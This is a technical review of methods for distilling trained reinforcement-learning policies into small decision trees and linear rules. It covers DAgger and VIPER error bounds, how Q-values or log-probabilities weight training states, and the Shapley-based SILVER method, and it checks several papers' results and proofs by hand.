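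The two bounds use different error rates, and the one for DAgger is usually harder to keep low. In Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, a small network trained to copy a scripted player of the shooting game Doom took a different action from the player in 22.7% of the states the network visited, and in 14.9% after retraining with DAgger. The states DAgger adds can also burden a small tree, since, as Li, Yu and colleagues point out, some of them never occur in the teacher's play but still influence the tree's structure.

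### What 99% agreement means over 500 steps

In CartPole, with T = 500 and an error rate of ε = 0.01, the bound for behaviour cloning is 500² × 0.01 = 2,500 points. This bound is uninformative because no policy can lose more than the maximum return of 500. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 25 points only if the surrogate disagrees with its teacher in no more than one state in 10,000.

The bound for DAgger is u × 500 × 0.01 = 5u. If no wrong push lowers the return by more than one point (u = 1), the surrogate loses at most 5 points. When u is 100 or more, this bound is also uninformative.

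Bastani and colleagues note that u is of order T in CartPole if a fallen pole earns no further rewards, because in some states one wrong push makes the pole fall. They take the largest gap over all states, but Ross and colleagues need only the largest gap over states that the surrogate visits, so u depends partly on the surrogate. A surrogate that always keeps the pole near upright, where wrong pushes are easy to correct, has a small u.

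If a surrogate agrees with the original policy on 99% of steps and its disagreements are independent, a 500-step episode contains five disagreements on average, and the chance of having none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. In CartPole, five wrong pushes with the pole upright do no harm, and the surrogate still scores 500. A walking robot that also earned one point per step over 500 steps, but fell at the first disagreement, would collect about 98 points on average, a fifth of the maximum. If only one disagreement in ten made it fall, it would collect about 393.

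The same error rate can therefore preserve all of the return, 79% of it or 20% of it, depending on how many errors the policy can correct. In practice, errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of state, so more episodes contain none, while others contain several in a row.

### Surrogates too small to match the teacher

Newer theory has weakened the case against behaviour cloning, but mostly for copies large enough to match the teacher. Foster and colleagues studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a copy for giving the teacher's action a low probability. They proved that, when the teacher is deterministic, the lost return grows in proportion to T rather than T². In their experiments on Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards rescaled to the length of the episode, copies of trained agents did no worse in longer episodes. The proof assumes that the set of possible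 copies contains the teacher. This is plausible when one network copies another, but a tree with ten leaves can rarely reproduce a network exactly.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examine what happens without that assumption, as when a strong teacher is distilled into a weaker student. They find that for any method that adds up errors step by step, the fitted copy's error over whole episodes can exceed that of the best copy of its type by a factor that grows at least in proportion to T. This applies to the objectives that interactive methods such as DAgger use.

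Experiments agree with this account. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) copied teachers that had information the copies lacked, so an exact match was impossible. The loss from behaviour cloning rose strongly with episode length, and the loss from DAgger rose less. Foster and colleagues had found little such effect in similar tasks where the copies could match their teachers, so the paper suggests that the mismatch is a more basic cause than a shortage of data.

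*On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) splits the loss into a part that shrinks with more data and a part that remains because even the best available policy disagrees with the teacher somewhere. This split matters more for interpretable surrogates than the original T² bound does. In the paper's bounds, the remaining error rate is multiplied by T² for behaviour cloning and by uT for interactive methods. Collecting more episodes does not reduce this error rate. A larger tree may reduce it, but would be harder to read.

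### Why the guarantee does not cover decision trees

DAgger's guarantee depends on a "no-regret" fitting method, meaning that over many rounds, the average error of the surrogates it produces approaches that of the best single surrogate in hindsight. Ross and colleagues get this property by using a strongly convex loss, a bowl-shaped function of the surrogate's parameters with a single lowest point.

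The error of a decision tree is not such a function, because it jumps as a threshold moves past a data point, and changing the feature at the top of the tree changes the meaning of everything below it. The usual fitting algorithm, CART, is greedy. It picks the split that looks best at the moment, then splits each part the same way, and never revises an earlier choice. Bastani and colleagues state that no known method gives trees the property that DAgger needs, and that their use of CART is a heuristic.

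Perfect fitting would not fully solve the problem. Li and Zhang construct a task in which every method that only runs policies from a given set has an average regret that never shrinks, because each new policy changes the states on which it is judged in the next round. They restore the guarantee by mixing several policies and picking one at random at every step, but a reader would then have to follow several trees and the random choice between them.

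With trees, DAgger is no longer guaranteed to find a good policy. The performance-difference lemma and the uTε inequality still hold for any tree it finds, and researchers can measure that tree's return directly.

### Training data and visited states

The bounds on lost return depend on the length of the episode, the return lost per mistake and the error rate in the states that the teacher or the surrogate visits when it runs. They do not depend on the data that trained the teacher. The theory therefore does not show whether learning from a replay memory full of old and exploratory behaviour makes DQN, SAC and TD3 easier or harder to copy. They might be easier to copy because they have learned about many states off their usual path, or harder because such mixed data could produce a less regular policy.

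Suppose DQN and PPO produced two networks that choose the same action in every state of CartPole. A given surrogate would disagree with both in the same states and lose the same amount of return, even though one network learned from a replay memory and the other from fresh episodes. The values in the lemma would also be identical, because they are the true returns of the teacher's policy, not the network's estimates of them.

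Papers on distillation often call DAgger "on-policy" because it uses states that the surrogate visits. In this sense, one can distil a DQN teacher on-policy even though DQN is an off-policy algorithm.

Training data can still matter indirectly, for example by affecting the teacher's skill in states it rarely visits. DAgger collects labels in those states, and a teacher that cannot recover from a mistake gives poor labels and makes u large. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN agents to find a goal in a small grid of four rooms and varied how long the agents kept exploring. Longer exploration made the replay memory more diverse, and the resulting agents acted optimally in a larger share of the states they could reach, while their return in training hardly changed. Two teachers with equal returns can therefore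 differ in the quality of their labels.

However, a replay memory does not ensure good labels. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that deep Q-networks made poor decisions in states only slightly different from those they normally visit (*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained ten agents per algorithm on each of four MuJoCo robots, then started each agent from the middle of another agent's successful episodes. The table compares the algorithms by how often the robot fell when started from states that PPO agents had reached. The PPO agents that had reached these states fell in at most 4% of cases.

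| Robot | SAC (off-policy) | TD3 (off-policy) | PPO (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 49% | 78% | 82% |
| Walker2d | 15% | 25% | 70% |
| Hopper | 24% | 35% | 57% |
| Ant | 3% | 10% | 4% |

The results for Walker2d and Hopper fit the idea that replay data make a teacher more robust, but those for Humanoid and Ant do not, since TD3 did about as badly as PPO on Humanoid and worse on Ant. Lan and colleagues think SAC probably did best because its entropy term promotes exploration. The test is also probably harsher than DAgger, because different agents' states hardly overlapped, whereas a reasonable surrogate stays fairly close to its teacher.

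An agent can act well in states where its value estimates are wrong. On Humanoid, the Q-values of SAC agents averaged 590 in their own states but 305 in states from other SAC agents, even counting only the states from which they went on to succeed and earn about as much return as those agents. Such errors don't affect plain DAgger, which uses only the teacher's actions, but they can distort the weights in methods that weight states by Q-values.

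The randomness of the final policy can also affect the lost return indirectly. If a PPO teacher chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a deterministic surrogate that always picks the likelier action will disagree with 10% of the sampled labels. Foster and colleagues prove that a loss that grows with T² is sometimes unavoidable for random teachers, but not for deterministic ones. If the aim is to copy the most probable action, sampled labels are noisy, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that the difficulty of learning from recordings of a noisy teacher alone can grow exponentially with T.

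Researchers can avoid this noise by recording the network's most probable action, but they should then compare the surrogate with a teacher that also takes its most probable action. Randomness may also help behaviour cloning, because the recorded episodes then show the teacher recovering from its own mistakes.

Randomness does not separate off-policy from on-policy algorithms either. DQN and TD3 policies are deterministic without exploration, but SAC, which is also off-policy, produces a random policy, as the on-policy algorithms PPO and A2C do. To show that replay data themselves affect retention, researchers would have to vary the replay memory within one algorithm, as Weltevrede and colleagues did, and then distil the resulting teachers into surrogates of the same size.

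## What DQN, PPO and SAC teachers offer the copying method

The bounds on lost return have no term for where the teacher's training data came from, but the training algorithm determines what the teacher's network outputs. Plain DAgger needs only an action for each state, which any teacher can supply. Other methods also use the teacher's estimates of each action's value, which a DQN network supplies more readily than a PPO or SAC network.

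### How VIPER weights states

VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a version of Q-weighted DAgger for decision trees. In the performance-difference lemma, taking action a in state s costs V(s) − Q(s, a). VIPER gives each state a single weight, the cost of the worst action there:

```
w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)
```

VIPER adds two steps to DAgger before fitting each tree. It first computes a weight w(s) for every recorded state. It then samples a new data set from all the records so far, with probability proportional to weight, and CART fits the next tree to this data set.

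*viper verifiable reinforcement learning*, a later implementation by Safe RL Team, skips the resampling and passes the weights directly to the tree-fitting routine. On average, this has the same effect, but it avoids the noise of random sampling.

In one CartPole state the pole is nearly upright, and in another it is falling to the left and is close to 12 degrees from vertical.

| State | Q(push left) | Q(push right) | Teacher's action | Weight |
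|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly upright | 96 | 98 | right | 2 |
| About to fall left | 90 | 1 | left | 89 |

Suppose the records hold 90 states like the first and 10 like the second, and the tree is so small that it must give one answer for all of them. Plain DAgger chooses "right", which agrees with the teacher in 90 states, but the ten errors lose 89 points each, or 890 in total. After weighting, the ten dangerous states make up 83% of the data, so VIPER chooses "left". Its 90 errors lose 180 points in total. A tree large enough to separate the two kinds of state would match the teacher in both, with or without weights, so the weights should matter most for small trees.

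Bastani and colleagues prove that the general method loses at most T · ε, plus a term that does not grow with T. Here ε is the weighted error, so a mistake adds little to it in a state where mistakes do little harm. In DAgger's bound, u · T · ε, every mistake counts as much as the worst one. Both guarantees require a no-regret fitting method, so neither covers trees.

When there are only two actions, VIPER's weight equals the value lost by choosing the wrong one, but with more actions it can overstate that loss. If a lander's three actions have values of 100, 99 and −50, the weight is 150, and VIPER applies it equally to choosing the second-best action and choosing the one that crashes.

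A DQN teacher makes the weight easy to compute, because one pass through the network gives both V(s), its highest output, and the minimum, its lowest. But these outputs are only estimates, and *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) describes the values that Q-learning methods estimate as very inaccurate in practice. An error that raises all the Q-values of a state equally cancels out of the weight, but an error in the value of the worst action remains, and a trained agent takes that action only when it explores.

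### VIPER's trees

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on four tasks. One was Toy Pong, a simplified game in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Another was their version of CartPole, in which the agent also had to move the cart to the right.

| Task | Teacher | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | DQN | 769 | 21 | 21 |
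| Toy Pong | policy gradient | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| CartPole | policy gradient | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

On the first three tasks, the tree and its teacher both reached the maximum score, and on HalfCheetah the tree kept 96% of the teacher's return. But the HalfCheetah tree is far too large to read. The tree sizes can't show whether DQN teachers are easier to copy than policy-gradient ones, because each task had only one kind of teacher.

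Only the Pong experiment compared VIPER with plain DAgger. The DQN teacher saw the game's images, while the trees received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. Bastani and colleagues fitted trees with depth limits from 4 to 16 and looked for the smallest one that reached each score. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect 21 and 127 for a score of 20, while DAgger needed 7,967 and 3,459. This is strong evidence for VIPER's weights, but it comes from one game and one teacher with real Q-values.

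The toy Pong tree also had a flaw, even though it scored the maximum in all 50 test games. A solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding one node at the top, then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

### Log-probabilities in place of Q-values

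The critic in PPO or A2C estimates only V(s), so these teachers have no Q-values to put into the weight. Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the action's probability, log π(a|s), as the Q-value.

The justification comes from training with an entropy bonus like SAC's. O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, show that when such training has fully converged,

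```
Q(s, a) − V(s) = α · (log π(a|s) + H(s))
```

where α is the size of the bonus and H(s) is the policy's entropy in state s. V(s) and H(s) are the same for every action, so they cancel when one compares two actions:

```
Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = α · (log π(a|s) − log π(b|s))
```

The difference in value between the best and worst actions is therefore α times the difference between their log-probabilities. VIPER does not require α, because multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change how the data is resampled.

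This argument holds only if training includes an entropy bonus and has converged, and the network is flexible enough to set the probabilities in each state independently. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove the formula for policies stored as a table with one entry for each state and action, but they expect it to hold approximately at best for neural networks.

PPO teachers often break the first condition. For example, the Hugging Face page for the CartPole PPO agent from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection of trained networks, lists an entropy coefficient of 0. Without an entropy bonus, training pushes the better action's probability towards 1 in every state, whether the other action would lose 2 points or 89. The log-probability then reflects how far training got in that state. States with a nearly upright pole occur thousands of times, so the network may give its preferred action a probability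 very close to 1 there. But states where the pole is about to fall become rare once the agent has learned to balance it.

The table applies this to the two CartPole states. The weight is the log-probability of the best action minus that of the worst. The probabilities in the second row are invented.

| Teacher | Probability of the wrong push, upright / falling | Weights, upright / falling |
|---|---|---|
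| Converged with α = 10 | 0.45 / 0.00014 | 0.2 / 8.9 |
| No entropy bonus | 0.001 / 0.1 | 6.9 / 2.2 |

In the first row, the weights have the same ratio as 2 and 89. In the second, their order is reversed, so VIPER would concentrate on the states where errors do the least harm.

With a small bonus, such as α = 0.01, a gap of just 2 points requires the better action to be e²⁰⁰ times as likely as the other. A network is unlikely to learn such a ratio, because the agent almost never tries an action once its probability is very low. If the network does become nearly deterministic, any probability below about 10⁻⁴⁵ rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so its logarithm is minus infinity and that state's weight is infinite. Setting a lower limit for the logarithm prevents this, but then every state in which the teacher's policy is nearly deterministic gets about the same weight.

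Researchers with a simulator could do without the substitute. They could put the agent in a recorded state, try each action once, let the PPO teacher choose every action after that, and average the returns over several attempts. This takes many more episodes, but it estimates the Q-values in the lemma directly and works equally well for DQN and PPO.

### Which teachers fit the method

Opinions differ on whether VIPER suits every teacher. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends VIPER to tasks with several agents, says VIPER accepts a teacher trained with any single-agent algorithm, but also says the weights come from a network that estimates Q-values. In their 2025 benchmark, Kohler and colleagues consider PPO teachers incompatible with Q-weighted DAgger because PPO doesn't compute a Q-function, and they do not use log-probabilities instead. They also exclude SAC teachers because SAC's actions are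 continuous.

SAC has a critic that estimates Q(s, a), but the weight also requires the minimum of Q over all actions, which is hard to find. DQN has a short list of actions to compare, whereas a robot with six joints has infinitely many combinations of torques. A search could look for the worst combination, but it would probably be an extreme movement that SAC hardly ever makes, for which the critic's estimate is unreliable. The weight also assumes that an action is either right or wrong, but a surrogate's torque is nearly always slightly off.

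Log-probabilities do not solve this problem either. SAC's entropy bonus meets one condition of the formula, but the log-probability of its Gaussian actions falls with the squared distance from the mean, regardless of how much moving away actually reduces the return. Weighting recorded actions by the returns that followed them would avoid the search for a worst action.

Because of these exclusions, the benchmark's comparison of copying methods is also partly a comparison of teachers. On the classic control tasks, Kohler and colleagues ran behaviour cloning and plain DAgger with both PPO and DQN teachers, but Q-weighted DAgger with DQN teachers only. DQN can't handle the continuous actions in some of those tasks, such as Pendulum, so the averages also cover different tasks. All the MuJoCo teachers used SAC, and all the Atari teachers used DQN. The comparison is cleanest on Atari, where Q-weighted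 DAgger did better than plain DAgger when both copied DQN teachers, with five runs each.

### An experiment that found no benefit

A year earlier, several of the same researchers had found that the weights made no difference. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduced INTERPRETER, which fits small oblique trees and converts them into Python programs. Each test in these trees uses either one feature or the difference between two, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. They found this in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time, by switching between plain and Q-weighted DAgger.

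They first tried both versions on classic control tasks with DQN and PPO teachers, using log π as the Q-value for PPO. For a given teacher and tree size, the two versions reduced the weighted error about equally well, even though only one was designed to. On Atari Pong, the two versions also produced trees with about the same average score at a given size. They note that this contradicts Bastani and colleagues' finding that plain DAgger needs a tree ten times as large.

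They suggest three possible reasons:

- Q-weighting may lose its advantage when the teacher does not provide well-estimated Q-values.
- Oblique tests may make the difference smaller.
- INTERPRETER limits the number of leaves in a tree, while Bastani and colleagues limited its depth.

The first reason looks the most important for Pong. INTERPRETER's Atari teachers were all trained with PPO, so the weights in that experiment were log-probabilities, whereas Bastani and colleagues had a DQN teacher. The Pong result therefore tests weighting by log-probabilities more than weighting by Q-values. The DQN teachers on the classic control tasks had Q-values, but according to the paper's appendix their training had not converged, so those values may have been poor.

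The other two reasons are also plausible. An oblique test can compare the ball with the paddle directly, so even an unweighted oblique tree may have enough splits for the critical states. A depth limit lets a tree split every branch to the same level, even where the choice hardly matters, whereas a leaf limit makes the fitting routine put its splits where they reduce the error most. This could remove much of the waste that Bastani and colleagues measured in DAgger's trees.

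INTERPRETER also computes the weight differently. It subtracts the lowest Q-value from the average over all actions, whereas VIPER subtracts it from V(s). With two actions this only halves every weight, but with three it can change how states rank by weight. If the Q-values are 100, 99 and −50, INTERPRETER's weight is about 100. If they are 100, −50 and −50, so that only one action avoids disaster, the weight is 50. VIPER's formula gives 150 in both cases.

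The two sets of results are compatible if Q-weighting helps when a well-trained DQN supplies the values but does little when log-probabilities replace them. Testing this would require copying DQN and PPO teachers for the same game into trees of the same type and size, with and without weights.

### Scoring every action by its advantage

VIPER gives each state one weight and treats all wrong actions in that state alike. In their 2021 work on neural-to-tree distillation, Li, Yu and colleagues use the value of each action separately. They train the tree to maximise the teacher's advantage for the tree's actions, A(s, tree(s)), summed over the states that the teacher visited. In the lander's state with values 100, 99 and −50, choosing the second action instead of the first lowers this sum by 1, and choosing the third lowers it by 150.

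Li, Yu and colleagues had to change how the tree grows. CART judges a split by how much it improves the two resulting groups. If both groups would still choose the same action as before, the total cost doesn't change, so all such splits score as no improvement and CART picks one arbitrarily. They instead measure how evenly the costs are spread over the actions (the entropy of the costs), which can show progress before the chosen action changes.

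The sum is unreliable for small trees because the states come from the teacher's episodes, so a second version of the method adds the penalty for disagreeing with the teacher. The table shows CartPole returns, averaged over ten runs, for copies of a teacher that scored 200. That teacher was trained with Ape-X, a distributed method related to DQN. The VIPER column shows results for a version of VIPER that uses only the teacher's episodes.

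| Maximum number of tests | Behaviour cloning | VIPER without new states | Advantage only | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 29 | 15 | 57 |
| 7 | 168 | 181 | 113 | 194 |
| 31 | 190 | 169 | 199 | 195 |
| 63 | 191 | 168 | 171 | 187 |

The pure advantage objective does badly for small trees, as expected from the theory, and adding the penalty fixes most of the problem. Across CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot (in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum), one of the paper's variants had the highest return in 15 of 18 settings. However, the comparison favours the new method, because it included four variants of that method and only three older methods, and because the authors chose the penalty's strength by the returns it produced.

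The paper gives the teachers' returns as −63.2 on MountainCar and −102.0 on Acrobot. These numbers are probably swapped, since the DQN teacher that Ringer and Tokic used on MountainCar scored −101. As printed, they would mean that nearly all the trees beat their teacher on Acrobot and scored far below it on MountainCar.

On Pong, with a tree size of at most 80, the advantage method scored about as well as full VIPER while using only states from the teacher's games. Full VIPER scored 21, but VIPER restricted to those states scored −7.6. The advantage tree also visited states more like the teacher's, with a statistical distance of 0.09 from them, compared with 0.34 for full VIPER. So better use of the teacher's values can sometimes replace collecting new states, at least when those values come from a DQN.

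Li, Yu and colleagues argue that their method works for any neural policy, however it was trained. For a PPO teacher they assume an entropy bonus with α = 1, as in the log-probability substitute. The advantage of an action then equals log π(a|s), and the tree maximises the total log-probability that the teacher assigns to the tree's actions. This is a reasonable way to imitate a teacher even if the probabilities carry little information about returns. But an action with a probability close to zero gets a very large penalty, so a few states in which PPO puts almost all the probability on one action can dominate the fit.

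The experiment used a driving simulator in which a car has to avoid pedestrians. The PPO teacher scored 16.6 and a random policy 8.5. The tree trained by behaviour cloning scored 15.4, or 86% when normalised, and the tree trained by the advantage method with its penalty scored 16.0, or 94%. The standard deviations were about 7. If they are for single episodes and each average covers 100 episodes, the difference of 0.6 between the two trees is smaller than its standard error of about 1, so the experiment does not show that the advantage objective helps with PPO teachers.

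### A linear policy with an advantage term

Dispoto and colleagues combine advantages and imitation in a different kind of surrogate, a linear policy that gives each action a probability. It maximises

```
Σ_s Σ_a π_surrogate(a|s) · A(s, a)  −  η · Σ_s Σ_a (π_surrogate(a|s) − π_teacher(a|s))²
```

over states from the teacher's episodes. The first term favours actions that the teacher values, and the second keeps the surrogate's probabilities close to the teacher's.

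The objective has the same form as the lower bound on the surrogate's return, but its penalty is far weaker. The penalty weight η was 0.01 or 0.001 in the classic control experiments, compared with 495,000 in the bound for γ = 0.99. The theory explains why both terms belong in the objective, but it does not guarantee the performance of the trained surrogates.

The main experiment used a DQN teacher on a pole-balancing task with 100 actions. The force on the cart was three times the sine of a number between 0 and 4π, so most forces corresponded to about four different actions. A method that copies the teacher's exact choice has to learn which of these actions the teacher preferred, whereas the advantage term gives them the same value. With 3, 5 or 10 recorded episodes and six random seeds, adding this term to imitation gave a higher average return and less variation. The task was designed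 to have this redundancy, so the results show the advantage term's effect under favourable conditions.

On a version of MountainCar with 50 actions, imitation alone came close to the DQN teacher, which the authors attribute to single errors having little effect there. They also copied a trading agent that had learned Q-values with fitted Q-iteration, an older off-policy method, using groups of decision trees instead of a neural network. The linear copy reduced the strategy to buying when the volume of buy orders at the best price exceeded that of sell orders, and selling in the opposite case. This was profitable in a simulation without transaction costs.

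All three teachers that Dispoto and colleagues tested learned values for a finite set of actions. They leave continuous actions to future work. They also did not test PPO teachers, which would first require estimating the advantages.

### Which action to record

With PPO and SAC teachers, one must also choose what the surrogate should copy. One can record the action the teacher happened to draw, its most probable action, or, as Dispoto and colleagues do, the full list of action probabilities. VIPER's theory assumes a teacher with exactly one action per state, which fits DQN directly but fits PPO only if one takes the most probable action.

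With enough data, a deterministic tree learns the same policy from sampled actions as from the teacher's most probable actions, because the most common label in each leaf is usually the most probable action. With little data, it may not. If PPO chooses "left" with a probability of 0.6 throughout a leaf that holds 11 records, there is a 25% chance that most of the labels are "right". The tree may also add tests that only separate labels that differ by chance. A DQN teacher without exploration produces no such noise, so recording sampled actions from PPO puts PPO at a disadvantage unrelated to on-policy training.

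The choice also changes the teacher's return, which is the baseline for the surrogate. Suppose a PPO teacher for CartPole averages 450 when it samples its actions and 500 when it always takes the most probable one, and a tree averages 480. The tree retains 107% of the first return and 96% of the second. The apparent improvement over the first return comes entirely from removing the teacher's randomness. The second return is the fair baseline for a deterministic tree, and the equivalent for a SAC teacher is to run the mean action. Reporting both returns would show how much the randomness lowers the teacher's performance.

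Deterministic teachers also make arbitrary choices. When two Q-values are almost equal, a tiny change in the state can switch a DQN's action, and a tree needs extra tests to follow these switches even though they don't affect the return. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) reports a related case, in which VIPER copied an exact planning algorithm on PotholeWorld, a small driving task. When two actions were equally good, the authors made the planner keep the action it chose in neighbouring states, which stopped it from switching back and forth. The resulting policies were simpler and still earned the best possible reward.

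## Shapley-based surrogates for DQN, PPO and A2C

VIPER suits some teachers better than others because its weights come from Q-values. In early 2025, Li and colleagues proposed a method that uses only the teacher's choices, so it could treat all teachers the same way. It turns a trained network into a linear rule, like the five-number CartPole rule quoted earlier. They applied it to DQN, PPO and A2C, and concluded that it "preserves the original models' performance" for both off-policy and on-policy algorithms.

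This first version was a workshop paper. The 2025 contents page of the Reinforcement Learning Journal (RLJ) lists a later version under a slightly different title. Later papers credit the journal version with adding a fidelity formula and the name SILVER, short for "Shapley value-based interpretable policy via explanation regression". The range of tasks does not seem to have grown. Qian and colleagues still describe SILVER in 2026 as a method for simple two-action tasks such as CartPole and MountainCar, and the CartPole rules they attribute to the journal version have the same coefficients as those in the workshop paper.

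### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's joint payoff among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time in random order. Each member's share is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that member joins:

```
φ_i = Σ  |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!  ·  [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]
```

The sum runs over every group C that does not contain member i. Here, v(C) is the payoff of C, and n is the size of the whole team. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of C have joined before i.

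Li and colleagues treat the features of a state as the members and the teacher's output as the payoff. The output is the number of the chosen action if the teacher is deterministic, or the probability of an action if it is stochastic. They calculate v(C) by averaging the output over the teacher's visited states in which the features in C have their current values.

Suppose a CartPole teacher sees only the pole's angle and angular velocity, and "left" counts as −1 and "right" as 1. It pushes right in the current state. Its average output is 0 over all states, 0.4 over states with the same angle, and 0.8 over states with the same angular velocity. Then

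```
φ_angle            = ½ · [ (0.4 − 0) + (1 − 0.8) ] = 0.3
φ_angular velocity = ½ · [ (0.8 − 0) + (1 − 0.4) ] = 0.7
```

The two values add up to 1, which is the teacher's output in this state minus its average output. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and it holds for any number of features.

The number of feature groups doubles with each added feature, from 16 for CartPole's four features to 65,536 for 16 features. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Simsek (2025) call the computation this requires an obstacle to using Shapley values and propose a faster approximation.

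### From Shapley values to a linear rule

SILVER builds its surrogate in six steps:

1. Run the teacher and record the states it visits. For CartPole, Li and colleagues used 100 episodes.
2. Compute the Shapley value of every feature in each recorded state. Each state then has a list of Shapley values, its Shapley vector.
3. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions, using k-means, which repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors.
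4. Find boundary points, which are equally far from the centres of two clusters. Li and colleagues assume that the teacher is undecided between two actions there.
5. Look up the states that these vectors came from.
6. Fit a linear function to those states. The surrogate takes one action where the function is positive and the other where it is negative.

As printed in the paper, step 4 minimises the squared distance to one centre minus the squared distance to the other. That would pick the point furthest to one side, so Li and colleagues presumably meant the absolute value of the difference. The algorithm also produces only one boundary point for each pair of actions, but a line in MountainCar's two-dimensional state space needs at least two points and the boundary in CartPole needs four, so they must have used more.

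The paper also does not explain what the regression predicts. But in all six printed rules, the last feature (the angular velocity in CartPole, the speed in MountainCar) has a weight of exactly −1, which would result from predicting that feature from the others along the boundary.

SILVER fits its surrogate to the states where the teacher is undecided, which VIPER would mostly ignore. A DQN teacher's two Q-values are equal in these states, so VIPER gives them a weight of zero. SILVER's choice makes sense if the teacher's decision boundary is nearly straight, because a line through the undecided states then gives the right action everywhere else. If the boundary is curved, some states end up on the wrong side of the line, and the fit does not account for how much return the surrogate loses in them.

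The contribution of the Shapley values is also unclear. A PPO network already outputs the probability of each action, so one could find states with no clearly preferred action by looking for probabilities near 0.5. For a DQN, one could look for nearly equal Q-values. Li and colleagues compared their surrogates only with the original networks, so their experiments do not show whether using Shapley values works better than these simpler methods.

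### The uniqueness proof

Li and colleagues offer a proof that a unique boundary separates the Shapley vectors of the two actions. The proof relies on efficiency, the property that the Shapley values in each state add up to the teacher's action minus its average action, ā. If CartPole's actions are numbered 0 for left and 1 for right, the values add up to −ā in every state where the teacher pushes left and to 1 − ā where it pushes right. The vectors therefore lie on two parallel planes, and any parallel plane between them separates the two actions.

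The printed proof puts the boundary where the values add up to ā + ½. If the teacher pushes right in half of the states, the two planes are at −0.5 and 0.5, and this boundary is at 1, beyond both. The boundary separates the actions only if the teacher pushes right in less than a quarter of the states. The midpoint between the two planes is at ½ − ā.

With that correction, the boundary separates the two actions, but it isn't very informative. The Shapley values sum to the number of the teacher's action minus a constant, so sorting states by this sum is the same as sorting them by the teacher's action. The boundary is unique only if it must be equally far from both planes.

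Treating actions as numbers causes more trouble when there are more than two actions. LunarLander numbers its actions 0 for doing nothing, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. This places the main engine between the two side engines, and a different numbering would produce different Shapley values for the same policy. The proof also assumes a deterministic policy. For the action probabilities of PPO and A2C, the sum of the Shapley values varies continuously from state to state, so the vectors don't fall on two planes.

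Even a correct proof of this kind would not guarantee a good surrogate, because a flat boundary in the space of Shapley vectors can correspond to a curved boundary in the state space, and no step of the argument involves the return.

### Results on CartPole and MountainCar

Li and colleagues ran each network and each surrogate for ten episodes. On CartPole, all three surrogates reached the maximum score of 500. This is a weak test because scores are capped, and ten perfect episodes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

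On MountainCar, the PPO and A2C surrogates scored higher than their teachers, and the DQN surrogate scored slightly lower. Li and colleagues show these returns only in a bar chart. They also report that all three surrogates had a smaller standard deviation than their teachers, which they interpret as greater stability. Their project page, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Shapley Values*, reports a 23% reduction in variance across the tested environments. With ten episodes per policy, measured variances can easily differ this much even when two policies have the same true variance. If returns follow a normal distribution, the ratio of the two measured variances falls between about 0.25 and 4 in 95% of comparisons.

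### Working the rules by hand

The rules are short enough to check with a calculator. For the other two CartPole rules, given below, the action is also to push left if f is positive and right otherwise.

```
DQN:  f = -0.5*position - 0.687*velocity - 1.09*angle - angular_velocity - 0.018
A2C:  f = -0.4875*position - 0.9811*velocity - 1.09*angle - angular_velocity
```

All the weights are negative, as in the PPO rule, so the three surrogates mostly agree. They differ in how strongly they react to the cart's position. Suppose the cart is at rest 1 unit right of the centre, with the pole upright but swinging left at 0.4 radians per second. Then f is −0.12 for DQN and −0.09 for A2C, so both push right, which lets the pole tip further left before the cart follows it back to the centre. For PPO, f is 0.21, so it pushes left at once to catch the pole.

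The MountainCar rules work in the same way:

```
DQN:  f = 0.013*position - speed + 0.0033
PPO:  f = 0.35*position  - speed - 0.3
A2C:  f = 0.003*position - speed - 0.12
```

In this task the position runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and the velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. The DQN rule pushes left if the velocity is below 0.013 × position + 0.0033, a threshold that stays between −0.012 and 0.011. Except at low speeds, the rule therefore pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. This solves the task in the same way that one gets a swing to go higher. Under the standard equations of motion, a car that starts at −0.5 moves right until about −0.27, rolls back and up the left slope to about −1.1, and then has enough speed to leave the valley on the right.

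The PPO and A2C rules fail. The largest possible value of f is 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.07 − 0.3 = −0.02 under the PPO rule and 0.003 × 0.6 + 0.07 − 0.12 ≈ −0.05 under the A2C rule. Both are negative, so both rules push right in every state. The engine is too weak for that to work, so the car would stay in the valley and score −200. But the chart shows both surrogates doing better than their teachers on an axis that ends at −180, so Li and colleagues can't have tested these formulas on raw positions and speeds.

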